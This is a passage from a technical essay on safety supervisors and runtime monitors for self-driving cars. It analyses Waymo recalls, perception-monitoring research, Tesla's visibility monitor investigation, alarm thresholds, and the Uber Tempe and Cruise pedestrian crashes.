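Shared resources can cause failures of this type even if every car follows a sensible rule. Suppose 800 cars each request help from a remote agent once an hour, and each request takes 30 seconds. About seven agents will be busy at any moment. If a power cut makes every car request help once every three minutes, the operator will need about 133 agents. With fewer, cars will queue at the junctions, which an analysis of a single car would not predict.

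### Floodwater

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio came to a flooded section of road with a speed limit of 40 mph. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that might be too deep to cross, slowed down and kept going. The Washington Times (2026) reports that the flood swept the car away and that nobody was injured.

Here the software recognised the hazard and a rule triggered, but the response was wrong. Engineers keeping a list of hazards could still have marked floodwater as covered. The filing, which covers 3,791 vehicles, limits the defect to faster roads. The design may reflect the risk that a car stopping on a fast road will be hit from behind, but the filing doesn't explain it.

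Waymo's first remedy was to narrow the ODD. On the day of the incident, it began using weather controls and map changes to exclude times and places with a higher risk of flooding on fast roads. That may not have been enough, since CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas in May because its taxis were entering flooded streets.

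### Closed freeway lanes

The June 2026 recall of 3,871 vehicles followed 13 entries into closed freeway work zones, which NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) lists by date. One car on 11 April and five on 19 April drove past ramp closure signs in Phoenix without recognising them. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones into lanes with active construction.

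In Phoenix, the software missed the signs, so no rule about closed ramps could trigger. In the Bay Area, according to Waymo, the cars failed to recognise the work zone, gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. The second cause is a wrong rule, because it ranks a closed lane as less dangerous than those hazards when workers may be on foot there.

Twelve of the 13 entries come from two days. The cars ran similar software and met the same closures, so these events were far from independent and are statistically closer to three observations than to 13.

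Waymo updated the software between 16 and 29 June and began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. The problem returned in the autumn. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. The new recall covers 4,488 vehicles and, for now, takes them off freeways.

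California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on 11 November. The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* attributes the ban to two incidents. On 5 November, three cars entered a construction zone, and on 6 November, another tried to get past highway patrol vehicles that were deliberately holding back traffic.

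The second incident may show how narrowly engineers can define a fix. According to Waymo's 2 July filing with NHTSA, the update improved the response to emergency vehicles when the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The patrol vehicles were conducting a traffic break, which can happen outside a construction zone. A car that treats the patrol vehicles as slow traffic will try to overtake them, as it should in most other cases. The public accounts don't show whether the software lacked a rule for traffic breaks or had one that failed to trigger.

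### An officer behind a passing car

A second recall in November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* describes the crash behind it, on 8 May 2026. An officer waved a Waymo car to a stop, but crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. The junction looked clear, so the car moved off and collided with a vehicle that emerged from behind a large obstruction. A crash report from Austin, copied in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, probably describes the same collision, with the car at 8 mph and no reported injuries. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reports that Waymo completed its update on 6 November.

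On this account, the rule triggered but did not last. The difference is easy to show in temporal logic. A rule that applies only while the car can see the signal reads

□ (visible stop signal → stopped).

It permits the car to leave as soon as a van hides the officer. The rule that the officer has in mind is

□ (stop signal → (stopped W release)),

where W, the "weak until", means that the car stays stopped until the release comes, or for ever if it never comes. The same form suits a school bus, with the folding of the stop arm as the release.

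If the officer walks away without waving the car on, the words "for ever" in the second formula will keep it at the junction until someone fetches it. Engineers have to add another way to end the wait, such as a time limit or a remote agent. But a time limit may make the car leave too early, and a remote agent may give the wrong answer, as in Austin.

### Whether anyone could have foreseen these cases

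Floods, roadworks, school buses, police officers and broken traffic lights are all familiar to human drivers. At this level of detail, a group of engineers could have listed all of these hazards in an afternoon. This counts against the view that driverless cars fail mainly because they keep meeting situations that nobody has imagined.

Critics can answer that the list was too coarse to be useful. "Floodwater" does not specify what a car should do on a 40 mph road, and "police officer" does not cover an officer who disappears behind a van. More detailed entries would have prevented these events, but there is no obvious end to them. An analyst can complete a coarse list, but one detailed enough to decide the rules runs into the counting problem again.

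Hazard analysis partly solves this problem, because its guide words generate detailed entries from coarse ones. Applying "no" to the condition "the officer is visible" gives a description of the 8 May crash, and applying "early" to "the car drives on after the bus has folded its stop arm" describes the school-bus violations. The method would also produce thousands of other deviations, and the team would have to recognise which ones mattered. It would help less with the traffic break unless an analyst had already written down that slow vehicles ahead may be holding back traffic on purpose.

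The recalls are also a biased sample. A defect that appears in seven cars on one day will attract attention, but a hazard that one car meets once and survives may never appear in a public filing. The recalls could therefore understate how heavy the tail is. They do show that engineers can write a rule for a known hazard, correct it after failures and still find it inadequate, as happened with the closed lanes.

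### General rules and low crash rates

Engineers who favour general rules can point to how little harm these failures did. A car that wrongly enters a work zone can still keep its distance from the vehicles and people there. Waymo makes this argument in its school-bus filing with NHTSA, stating that the systems for detecting and avoiding pedestrians and collisions stayed fully functional as its cars passed the buses. On this view, a car with no entry for school buses in its list breaks the law, but its general rule about people in the road still prevents injury.

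The 11 entries into closed lanes in October and November caused no collisions, according to Waymo. This sample is too small to show that general rules make such entries safe, especially as some of the entries happened together. Even if each entry had a 24% chance of ending in a collision, there would be a 5% chance of seeing none in 11.

One of the five RSS rules requires care where the view is limited. Although it doesn't mention police officers, it might have prevented the crash at the junction, because a car that crept forward until it could see past the obstruction would have had more time to stop. None of the five rules would have helped in the flood.

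A collision in Santa Monica in January 2026 is harder to classify. HeadTopics reports that a Waymo car travelling at about 17 mph in a 25 mph school zone hit a nine-year-old girl who had climbed out of a car in a line of traffic. She had minor injuries. It also reports that NHTSA is investigating whether the car was careful enough near a school at drop-off time. With the half-second response and braking of 6 m/s² used earlier, a car needs about 8.6 metres to stop from 17 mph and 3.9 metres from 10 mph. Either speed can satisfy a general rule about people, depending on the assumptions made about children the car can't yet see. The reason to choose the lower speed is the nearby school, which is the kind of item a list of hazardous situations would include.

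The strongest evidence that an incomplete list can be good enough is the fleet's overall crash rate. Waymo claims that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, a figure Rivers quotes in his account of the November recalls. If this is even roughly right, the cars are much safer than the drivers they replace, despite all these gaps in their rules.

The Los Angeles Times' independent analysis of federal data gives the claim some support. *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes per million miles are falling. Accidents involving its cars in Los Angeles nevertheless tripled in a year as the company put more of them on the road. One would expect both trends from a growing fleet that improves gradually. They don't confirm the comparison with human drivers, which depends on matching the roads, the times of day and the definition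 of a serious crash.

A percentage reduction in crashes is also less certain when it is based on few crashes. Suppose a fleet had one serious crash over a distance in which human drivers would have had 20. That is 95% fewer, but with so few crashes the true reduction could be as low as 76%. With ten crashes instead of an expected 200, the observed reduction is still 95%, but the true reduction would be at least 91% at the same level of confidence.

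Even a precisely measured crash rate can obscure a situation that the car handles dangerously. If one mile in 10,000 runs through a work zone, and the car is 100 times as likely to crash there as elsewhere, the fleet's overall crash rate rises by only 1%. Passengers might reasonably accept that increase, but road workers would bear almost all of the added risk and could not learn of it from the fleet's crash rate. Crash rates also exclude delays, such as an emergency vehicle waiting 40 minutes behind stalled taxis.

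For a regulator who wants to know whether driverless cars reduce deaths overall, the fleet's crash rate is therefore the better evidence, and an incomplete list of hazardous situations is no reason to keep the cars off the road. An engineer writing a supervisor's rules needs the incident records, because they identify the conditions in which the fleet's average crash rate is misleading.

### A rule for everything else

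Engineers can make any list complete by adding a final entry that makes the car slow down and stop somewhere safe in any situation the other entries don't cover. The supervisor can apply this entry without identifying the hazard, as long as it detects that no other entry matches. The entry would cover a landslide or an escaped horse even if nobody had thought of either.

The power cut in San Francisco showed that stopping can cause problems when many autonomous cars do it at once. Engineers could reduce these problems by capping the number of autonomous cars in one district, or by having each car clear the junction before it stops.

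More fundamentally, an entry for everything else works only if the supervisor detects that it is in an unlisted situation. The car in San Antonio had detected the water, so a stricter rule could have stopped it. The six cars in Phoenix did not detect the closure signs, so their software treated the road ahead as an ordinary open ramp, and a rule for everything else would not have applied.

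## Whether the supervisor can observe what its rules refer to

Engineers write rules about distances, pedestrians, lanes and closed ramps, but a supervisor has only estimates of these from its sensors and software. A safety margin can cover small errors in the estimates, but it can't help if the software has missed an object altogether.

### Adding a margin for measurement error

With the more cautious of the RSS settings used earlier, a car at 30 m/s must stay 79 metres behind another at the same speed. Suppose the supervisor measures a gap of 85 metres, and its error has a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with a standard deviation of 5 metres. If the supervisor knows nothing else about the gap, the probability that the true gap is too short is

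P(g < 79) = Φ((79 − 85) / 5) = Φ(−1.2) ≈ 11.5%,

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below x.

To cut this probability to 0.1%, the measured gap must be about 94.5 metres, which is 3.09 standard deviations above the limit. The car then keeps an extra 15.5 metres because of measurement error alone. If every car kept this gap, the lane would carry about 1,100 cars an hour instead of 1,300.

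The safe distance of 79 metres is also an estimate, because it depends on the speed of the car ahead. If the supervisor overestimates that speed by 1 m/s, the formula gives a distance almost 4 metres too short. Suppose the speed error has a standard deviation of 1 m/s and is independent of the error in the gap. If the measured gap is 85 metres, the probability that the true gap is shorter than the safe distance is then about 17%. The measured gap has to be about 98 metres for that probability to fall to 0.1%.

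Averaging can shrink the margin. The average of 25 readings with independent errors has a standard deviation of 1 metre instead of 5, so a margin of about 3 metres is enough for the gap. But a slightly misaligned camera makes the same error in every reading, and averaging doesn't remove it.

The margin also depends on rare, large errors. Suppose the software confuses two vehicles in 1% of readings, and the error in those readings has a standard deviation of 20 metres. The 15.5-metre margin then fails about 0.3% of the time, three times as often as planned. Engineers who fitted the normal distribution to a few hundred ordinary readings could easily overlook these errors.

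### When the car ahead is missing

Suppose the software misses the car 85 metres ahead and reports the next one, 200 metres ahead. The reported gap is 115 metres too long, or 23 standard deviations, even if the software measured the distance to the second car perfectly. Even a margin of 100 metres would not reveal the problem. If the software misses the car ahead in one situation in 1,000, the rule fails at least that often, whatever the margin.

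Peters and Parnas treat a monitor's devices as a relation between real states and readings, which helps separate two problems. The first is limited precision. If the software rounds the gap to the nearest metre and delivers it 0.2 seconds late, then at a closing speed of 10 m/s the true gap may be up to 2.5 metres shorter than the reading. All the states that could have produced the reading are close together, so engineers can plan for the worst one.

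Very different states can also produce the same reading. A camera facing a low sun may produce the same white patch whether the road is empty or a pedestrian is standing 20 metres ahead. A monitor that has only this image must treat both cases alike. If it brakes, it raises a false alarm on every empty road with glare, and if it doesn't, the car hits the pedestrian. Telling the two cases apart requires more information, such as a reading from a different sensor or a later image taken in the shade of a building.

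### Why nobody has specified a pedestrian in pixels

Engineers would like to prove that the software reports a pedestrian whenever an image contains one. This requirement is easy to state in English, but no program can check it, because nobody has a mathematical definition of "contains a pedestrian" in terms of pixel values. Such a definition would have to include a child half hidden behind a van and exclude a life-size figure on a bus-shelter poster. *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic* (Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) calls writing formal specifications for such systems an open challenge, and cites *Formal Specification for Deep Neural Networks* (Seshia and colleagues, 2018).

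Engineers can formalise some related properties. For example, they can require that a network f gives the same answer for two nearly identical images x and x′:

if |xᵢ − xᵢ′| ≤ δ for every pixel i, then f(x) = f(x′).

This is precise, and a program can prove that some networks satisfy it. But a network that misses the pedestrian in both images also satisfies it.

During development, people mark the pedestrians in recorded images, and a program compares the software's output with their labels. Nobody labels the images during a drive. To check the detector directly, the supervisor would need the pedestrians' actual positions, and if it had those, the car wouldn't need the detector. The look-back check on missed frames finds some misses, but possibly too late to brake.

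### Comparing detections with each other

A monitor that doesn't know what is actually in the scene can still check whether the detections are consistent. For example, a car that is clearly visible in one frame shouldn't go undetected or be classified as a bicycle in the next. Hekmatnejad and colleagues introduced a language for such rules, spatio-temporal perception logic, in 2024. Kapoor and colleagues describe it as combining temporal logic with spatial logic, so engineers can write rules about all the objects in a scene and their positions in two or three dimensions.

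In simplified notation, a rule against vanishing objects might read

□ ∀o (clear(o) → next ∃o′ (class(o′) = class(o) ∧ overlap(o, o′) ≥ 0.3)).

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ∃ means "there is". An object o counts as clear if the detector is confident about it and it isn't near the edge of the image. The overlap is the area shared by the boxes around o and o′, divided by the total area they cover. If a box 40 pixels wide moves 10 pixels sideways, the overlap is 30/50, or 0.6, and the rule holds. If a box 20 pixels wide moves 15 pixels, the overlap is only 5/35, or 0.14. A cyclist crossing quickly could trigger a false alarm even with perfect detections, unless the software first predicts where the box should move.

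Engineers can write similar rules that compare two sensors. For instance, wherever the lidar measures a car-sized object in the lane, the camera software must also report one. A violation proves, without labeled data, that at least one of the two is wrong. It doesn't show which one, because heavy spray can produce a cluster of lidar points that looks like a solid object.

The rule's main weakness is that "for every" covers only the objects on the software's list, so an empty list satisfies it. Consistency rules can detect a pedestrian who flickers in and out of view or whom only one sensor has found. They can't detect a pedestrian whom no sensor ever reports, because the data then contain no inconsistency.

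### Carrying the uncertainty through the rule

Engineers can also adapt the rule to imperfect perception by replacing each measurement with an interval that very probably contains the true value. If the rule requires a gap of at least 79 metres, an interval of 82 to 98 metres satisfies it, an interval of 60 to 75 metres violates it, and an interval of 77 to 93 metres gives the result "unknown". *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier work that uses such intervals to evaluate a whole temporal-logic formula.

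The intervals widen quickly when a rule covers many instants. Suppose the monitor checks 17 successive readings and must be 90% sure that all 17 intervals are correct. The simplest safe method divides the permitted 10% error among them, so each interval must be correct with probability 99.4%. With wider intervals, the monitor returns "unknown" more often, and a supervisor that brakes at every "unknown" will brake often.

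### One monitor for many rules

Hoxha and colleagues wanted narrower bounds and a monitor that engineers wouldn't have to retrain for each new rule. Their rules concern the recent past, such as "the space in front has been clear for the last 1.6 seconds". Every condition has a margin, which is positive or zero when the condition holds. If a condition's margins at the last three time steps were 5, 3 and 4, the margin for "always" over those steps is the smallest, 3, and the margin for "at some point" is the largest, 5. Joining two conditions with "and" gives the smaller of their margins, and joining them with "or" gives the larger.

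Taking the smallest or largest value can't magnify an error. If every estimated margin is at most 2 too high, the result for the whole rule is also at most 2 too high. Engineers can therefore subtract enough from each estimate to cover its possible error, which gives a lower bound on the result for any rule that combines margins this way. If that bound is at least zero, the monitor certifies that the rule holds.

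The researchers compared two designs that use a neural network to estimate margins from images. The rolling monitor estimates the current margins of seven conditions and stores them, so a program can check the last 17 values of each. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the "always" and "at some point" margins for each condition over five periods. It produces 2 × 7 × 5 = 70 numbers, compared with 7 × 17 = 119 for the full history. The researchers prove that, for rules built from these 70 parts, no representation with less information would be enough, as long as the final calculation can't magnify errors. Engineers can combine the parts freely with "and" and "or", but a rule about floodwater would still need a new condition and new training.

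The allowance comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method that assumes nothing about the distribution of the errors. The researchers run the trained monitor on calibration episodes with known true positions and record how far it overestimated the margins in each. With 1,000 episodes and a target of 90%, they sort the errors and take the 901st smallest as the allowance. The error in a new episode then has at least a 90% probability of staying within the allowance.

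They tested both designs in a simulated crossing where a robot meets three pedestrians, and on the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which contains 8.8-second recordings of traffic. For a rule that the space in front has stayed clear over the longest period, the semantic-basis monitor needed an allowance of 0.56 in the simulation, compared with 2.25 for the rolling monitor and 6.68 for an interval method that divides the error as described above. On the Waymo data, the figures were 1.91, 2.94 and 5.49. Over the shortest period in the simulation, the rolling monitor did better, needing 0.21 compared with 0.33 for the semantic-basis monitor.

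The results are less encouraging for conditions that traffic often violates, three of which the paper labels s, τ and h. The table below gives the semantic-basis monitor's results on the Waymo data for rules requiring a condition to have held for the last 0.4 seconds. One version of the guarantee covers a randomly chosen moment in a scene, and a stricter version covers the whole scene.

| Condition | Moments at which the rule held | Moments certified, random-moment version | Unsafe moments wrongly certified, random-moment version | Moments certified, whole-scene version |
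|---|---|---|---|---|
| s | 96% | 85.0% | 31.9% | 52.0% |
| τ | 62% | 32.6% | 7.4% | 4.3% |
| h | 40% | 21.2% | 2.0% | 3.6% |
| All three | 34% | 2.6% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

For condition s, the monitor certified almost a third of the unsafe moments as safe. This doesn't break the guarantee, which permits the allowance to be too small at one moment in ten. Only 4% of the moments were unsafe, so the allowance could be too small at all of them and still meet the target, even though the car has a supervisor to detect those moments.

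The whole-scene version led to no wrong certificates in the test, but it almost never certified the combined rule, even though the rule held a third of the time. A supervisor that intervened whenever a certificate was missing would almost never let the car drive.

Hoxha and colleagues also report no false certificates for a lane-change rule, which the semantic-basis monitor certified 77% of the time. The rule held at 100% of the test moments, rounded to the nearest percent, so the monitor had almost no chance to issue a false certificate.

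Both versions of the guarantee hold only if new episodes are exchangeable with the calibration episodes, as if someone had shuffled them together before dividing them. This was plausible in the Waymo test because both sets were random samples from the same part of the dataset. A new city or the first snow of the winter could break the assumption without any sign in the monitor's output.

A level of 90% is also low for a car, because an hour of driving contains about 400 scenes of 8.8 seconds, and the allowance could be too small at some point in 40 of them. To guarantee at most one such scene in a million by this method, engineers would need 999,999 calibration scenes, or about 2,400 hours of driving with known true positions.

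The Waymo test also left out the hardest part of perception. The researchers drew 64-by-64-pixel bird's-eye images from the dataset, so the monitor never had to find a pedestrian in camera footage. The test shows that a monitor can estimate margins from a picture of the traffic, but gives little information about how well it does so when objects are missing from the picture.

### Rules written as reference images

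In their embedding temporal logic, Kapoor and colleagues try to avoid defining conditions such as "pedestrian" or "clear road" by having an engineer supply example images. An encoder, a neural network trained on large numbers of images, turns each image into a list of numbers called an embedding. Similar scenes tend to get similar embeddings, so the distance between two embeddings serves as a measure of how alike the scenes are.

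A condition holds if the current embedding z is close enough to at least one of the target embeddings z_g:

min_g ‖z − z_g‖ ≤ ε.

Engineers can then combine such conditions with the usual temporal operators. With photographs of flooded roads as targets, the rule "the view never resembles a flooded road" becomes

□ ¬(min_g ‖z − z_g‖ ≤ ε).

Nobody has to express water depth in pixels. Somebody still has to think of floods and collect the photographs.

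Which frames the monitor recognises now depends on the threshold ε, which the researchers set in two ways. The first is to choose the value with the best F1 score on labelled runs, and the second is to use conformal prediction. For the second, they look at the frames in each calibration run that show the target situation and find the one furthest from the target embedding. A threshold smaller than that distance would miss the frame. With 40 runs and a permitted error of 10%, they set ε to the 37th smallest of the 40 distances. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, there is then at least a 90% probability that the monitor will recognise every frame in it that shows the situation.

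This guarantee covers single conditions rather than whole temporal rules, and it doesn't limit false alarms. Whether it protects anyone depends on what the target images show. If they show flooded roads, the monitor will rarely miss a flood. If they show clear roads, the monitor will rarely fail to recognise a clear road, but a larger ε makes it more likely to accept a blocked road as clear.

In a simulated navigation task, the conformal threshold raised the share of goal frames the monitor recognised from 83% to 93%, but lowered its precision from 87% to 79%. For a zone the vehicle had to avoid, where misses matter more, the share recognised fell from 94% to 92%. The threshold with the best F1 score already recognised most of these frames, which left little room for the conformal method to improve.

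On simulated robot arms, embedding temporal logic had an average F1 score of 0.817, compared with 0.790 for the better of two other monitors that use embeddings. With the conformal threshold, it scored 0.789 and was no longer ahead. On recordings of real robot arms, it scored 0.813, while Qwen2-VL, a vision-language model, scored 0.390. That comparison covers only five episodes, and the Qwen2-VL model was a small one from 2024.

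Kapoor and colleagues haven't tested the method on road driving, where small objects may be a problem. In a camera image of 1,920 by 1,080 pixels with a 60-degree field of view, a pedestrian 50 metres away fills about 0.05% of the picture. An embedding of the whole image may hardly change when that pedestrian steps into the road. The researchers acknowledge that the method is limited by how well the encoder separates the situations that matter. It seems more promising for detecting a flooded road, which changes much of the picture, than for detecting a person.

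### Tesla's cameras in glare and fog

Radar doesn't need light, so glare that hides a lorry from a camera doesn't affect the lorry's radar echo. Tesla nevertheless began dropping radar in mid-2021 to rely on cameras alone. It added software, which the US regulator calls a degradation detection system, to detect when the cameras can't see well enough and warn the driver. The system is part of Full Self-Driving (FSD), which despite its name is a driver-assistance feature that a person must supervise. The driver is therefore the supervisor, and the degradation detection system is a monitor with an internal rule that the cameras must be able to see the road.

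NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation of this system on 17 October 2024 and upgraded it on 18 March 2026 to an engineering analysis, a more detailed stage of investigation. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the analysis covers an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes investigators reviewed, the system didn't detect common conditions such as glare or airborne dust, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. They also describe crashes in which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

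An alert is of little use if it comes too late for the driver to stop. Suppose a car at 30 m/s approaches a stationary vehicle, and the driver needs two seconds to respond before braking at 6 m/s². The car travels 135 metres before it stops, so the alert has to come at least 4.5 seconds before the car would hit the vehicle at its current speed.

In June 2024, the day after reporting the fatal crash to NHTSA, Tesla began developing an update to the system. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA also believes that limits in Tesla's data and labelling may have led to under-reporting. The investigation hasn't established a defect, and we can't calculate a failure rate from nine crashes in such a large fleet without knowing the distance driven with FSD in poor visibility. The crashes do support the concern that a monitor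 can miss the conditions it is meant to detect.

A supervisor with a reliable estimate of visibility could limit speed without identifying any object. It could treat the road as clear only as far as the cameras could detect a stationary car, and keep the vehicle slow enough to stop within that distance. Missing a car farther away would then do no harm. With a half-second response and braking of 6 m/s², a range of 60 metres allows 24 m/s (86 km/h), and a range of 30 metres allows about 16 m/s (58 km/h). But if glare cuts the range to 30 metres and the supervisor still assumes 60, it will allow 24 m/s, which is too fast to stop within the visible distance.

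On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests, many of them about how well the monitor can observe visibility (*Information Request ID EA26002-01*, 2026). The agency asked which conditions the system can't recognise, what confidence value triggers an alert, and how many true alarms, false alarms and misses Tesla counted for two versions of the software. It also asked for everything related to an internal Tesla document titled "Radar Saves Us", though the title alone isn't evidence of what the cameras missed.

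Other NHTSA requests concern false alarms. The agency asks why Tesla changed the colour of the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime in 2024. It also asks what Tesla has done since April 2023 to reduce unnecessary braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes led the system to miss more real hazards. The answers could show how Tesla weighed false alarms against missed hazards, which outsiders can rarely see for a system on the road.

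Tesla asked for more time to answer the request about unnecessary braking, and NHTSA (2026) extended the deadline from 12 August to 23 September. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026), written after a crash on 13 October, describes the investigation as still under way.

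## When the supervisor should intervene

Without changing the sensors or software, engineers can usually reduce false alarms only by accepting more missed hazards. The best alarm threshold depends on how often alarms are correct and what the car does in response.

### False alarms at 20 checks a second

A monitor that checks the situation 20 times a second makes 72,000 checks an hour. If it wrongly flags 1% of safe moments, it raises about 720 false alarms an hour, or one every five seconds. Suppose one moment in a million precedes a crash and the monitor catches half of those. The share of alarms that are right is then

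(0.5 × 10⁻⁶) / (0.5 × 10⁻⁶ + 0.01) ≈ 1 / 20,000.

Even this estimate is optimistic, because it assumes a car that crashes often. If the three seconds before a crash count as dangerous and the monitor checks 20 times a second, each crash accounts for 60 dangerous checks. One dangerous check in a million then means a crash every 833 hours. For a car that would otherwise crash once in 10,000 hours, dangerous checks are 12 times rarer, and only about one alarm in 240,000 would be right.

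In the original example, half of the alarms would be right only if the monitor wrongly flagged no more than one moment in two million, or about one every 28 hours.

### Waiting for several alarms in a row

A simple remedy is to intervene only after three consecutive alarms. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.01³, or one in a million, and the supervisor brakes needlessly about once every 14 hours.

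Waiting for three alarms in a row can delay the supervisor by much more than the tenth of a second that two extra checks take. If the monitor flags each dangerous moment independently with a probability of one half, the first alarm comes after two checks on average, and the third in a row after 14. The supervisor therefore acts 0.6 seconds later on average, and a car at 25 m/s travels another 15 metres in that time.

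False alarms also tend to come in bursts, because neighbouring camera frames are nearly identical. An overhead sign that looks like an obstacle may trigger ten alarms in half a second. If a tenth of the 720 false alarms come in bursts of ten, about seven bursts an hour will pass the three-alarm test. Requiring 11 alarms in a row would remove them, but a monitor that flags each dangerous frame half the time would then take more than three minutes on average to produce such a run. The running total that Kang and Seo used for their off-road robot handles gaps better, because a frame without an alarm lowers the total instead of resetting it.

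Engineers can also compare sensors instead of successive frames. In BMW's Level 3 system, at least two of three sensor channels must detect a violation before the car switches to its fallback. If three independent channels each wrongly flagged 1% of moments, at least two would raise a false alarm at the same moment about 21 times an hour, compared with 720 for a single channel. The car also doesn't have to wait for more frames, but a hazard that only one sensor can detect no longer triggers the fallback.

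### How sure the supervisor must be

The probability of danger that justifies braking depends on the harm from braking needlessly. Let p be the probability that an alarm is right, H the harm that braking would prevent, and h the expected harm from a needless intervention. Braking does more good than harm if

p × H > (1 − p) × h.

Suppose the car is hit from behind once in every 1,000 needless emergency stops, and such a collision is a tenth as harmful as the crash the supervisor is trying to prevent. Then h is one ten-thousandth of H, and braking is worthwhile if more than about one alarm in 10,000 is correct. In the first example, only one alarm in 20,000 is correct, so a supervisor that made an emergency stop at every alarm would do about twice as much harm as it prevented.

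Engineers can let the supervisor slow the car gently on weak evidence and brake hard only on strong evidence. Suppose mild braking causes a rear-end collision once in 100,000 times but still prevents the crash whenever an alarm is right. If that crash would be more than ten times as harmful as the rear-end collision, mild braking is worthwhile even when only one alarm in a million is right. This calculation leaves out discomfort and delay, and passengers would not tolerate mild braking every five seconds.

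Mild braking also has to start earlier than hard braking. From 25 m/s, a car needs 156 metres to stop at 2 m/s² but only 52 metres at 6 m/s². At the greater distance, the supervisor has less evidence about whether the danger is real.

### The one-second wait in Tempe

Uber had built a deliberate delay into the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. The NTSB reconstructed the crash from the car's recordings. The modified Volvo was travelling at about 45 mph at night when a woman pushed a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but kept changing how it classified her.

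| Time before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 s | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 s | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 s | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 s | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 s | Vehicle or unknown object, alternating | Along the next lane or stationary, alternating |
| 2.6 s | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 s | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 s | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
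| 1.2 s | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the classification changed, the software stopped using the record of where the woman had been, so it could not detect that she was crossing. When the classification stayed the same long enough to build up a new record, the software predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a lane would travel along it.

The software identified an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing deceleration faster than 5 m/s³. The software then suppressed braking for one second while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because a false alarm could cause an extreme manoeuvre. The software did not alert the operator during the delay, although Uber relied on her to take over.

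After the wait, the software would brake up to its limit only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to soften an unavoidable impact. The operator, who had been streaming a television show on her phone, took the steering wheel 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber's rules left the automatic brakes almost no role in an emergency. Uber defined an emergency as a situation in which the permitted braking was already too weak to prevent a collision. A second later, that braking could be enough only if the hazard had eased, for example because a pedestrian had stepped back.

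According to the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the pedestrian when the wait began. Immediate braking at 7 m/s² would have reduced the impact speed to about 18 mph. The police calculated that the car could brake at about 9 m/s² on that road, which would have stopped it after about 21 metres, just short of her. Both results assume that the brakes reach full force instantly. Removing only the wait would not have prevented the collision, because Uber also limited how fast braking could build up. With that limit, the car would still have hit her at about 35 mph.

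The Volvo also had a factory-fitted system to avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians, but it was inactive whenever Uber was testing its own system, which left the operator as the only supervisor. Uber officials said the two systems were incompatible, according to Streetsblog USA.

After the crash, Uber changed the software to keep an object's tracking history when its classification changes, and to brake as hard as its limits allow even when braking can't prevent the collision. Fortune (2019) reports Uber's claim that the revised software would have begun controlled braking more than four seconds before the impact. At that point the car was nearly 80 metres away, and braking at about 2.6 m/s² would have been enough to stop in time. Uber made this claim about a crash it had already studied, so it is weak evidence of how the software would handle the next unusual case. But the distances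 show how much more room to brake the car would have had with an earlier, correct prediction.

### The pull-over manoeuvre in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, stopped after a collision with a pedestrian in San Francisco, then moved again and worsened the pedestrian's injuries. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, Koopman (2024) compiled a timeline from two reports that Cruise had commissioned, one from a law firm and one from the engineering consultancy Exponent. He advises readers to assume that both present Cruise as favourably as possible. The law firm's report, which Cruise (2024) filed with a California regulator, describes the crash as the most severe in the company's history.

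A pedestrian was crossing against the signal when a human driver in the next lane hit her and threw her towards the Cruise car. She entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that the car could have avoided her by starting to brake when she entered the lane. The software sent the braking command about half a second later, and the car hit her at 18.6 mph. A front wheel ran over her, and the car stopped with her underneath 1.8 seconds after the impact.

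The car moved off again about a twentieth of a second later. The software had classified the collision as a side impact, and Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024) reports that this was why the car pulled over. It dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph.

The software classified a collision using the objects it had been tracking just before the impact. It tracked the pedestrian intermittently, and as she came close, the car's body hid much of her from the lidar. A camera on the left side showed her legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't classify or track them. There was also little to gain from pulling over. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, the car was already in the lane next to the kerb, but the software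 failed to identify this because of a location error.

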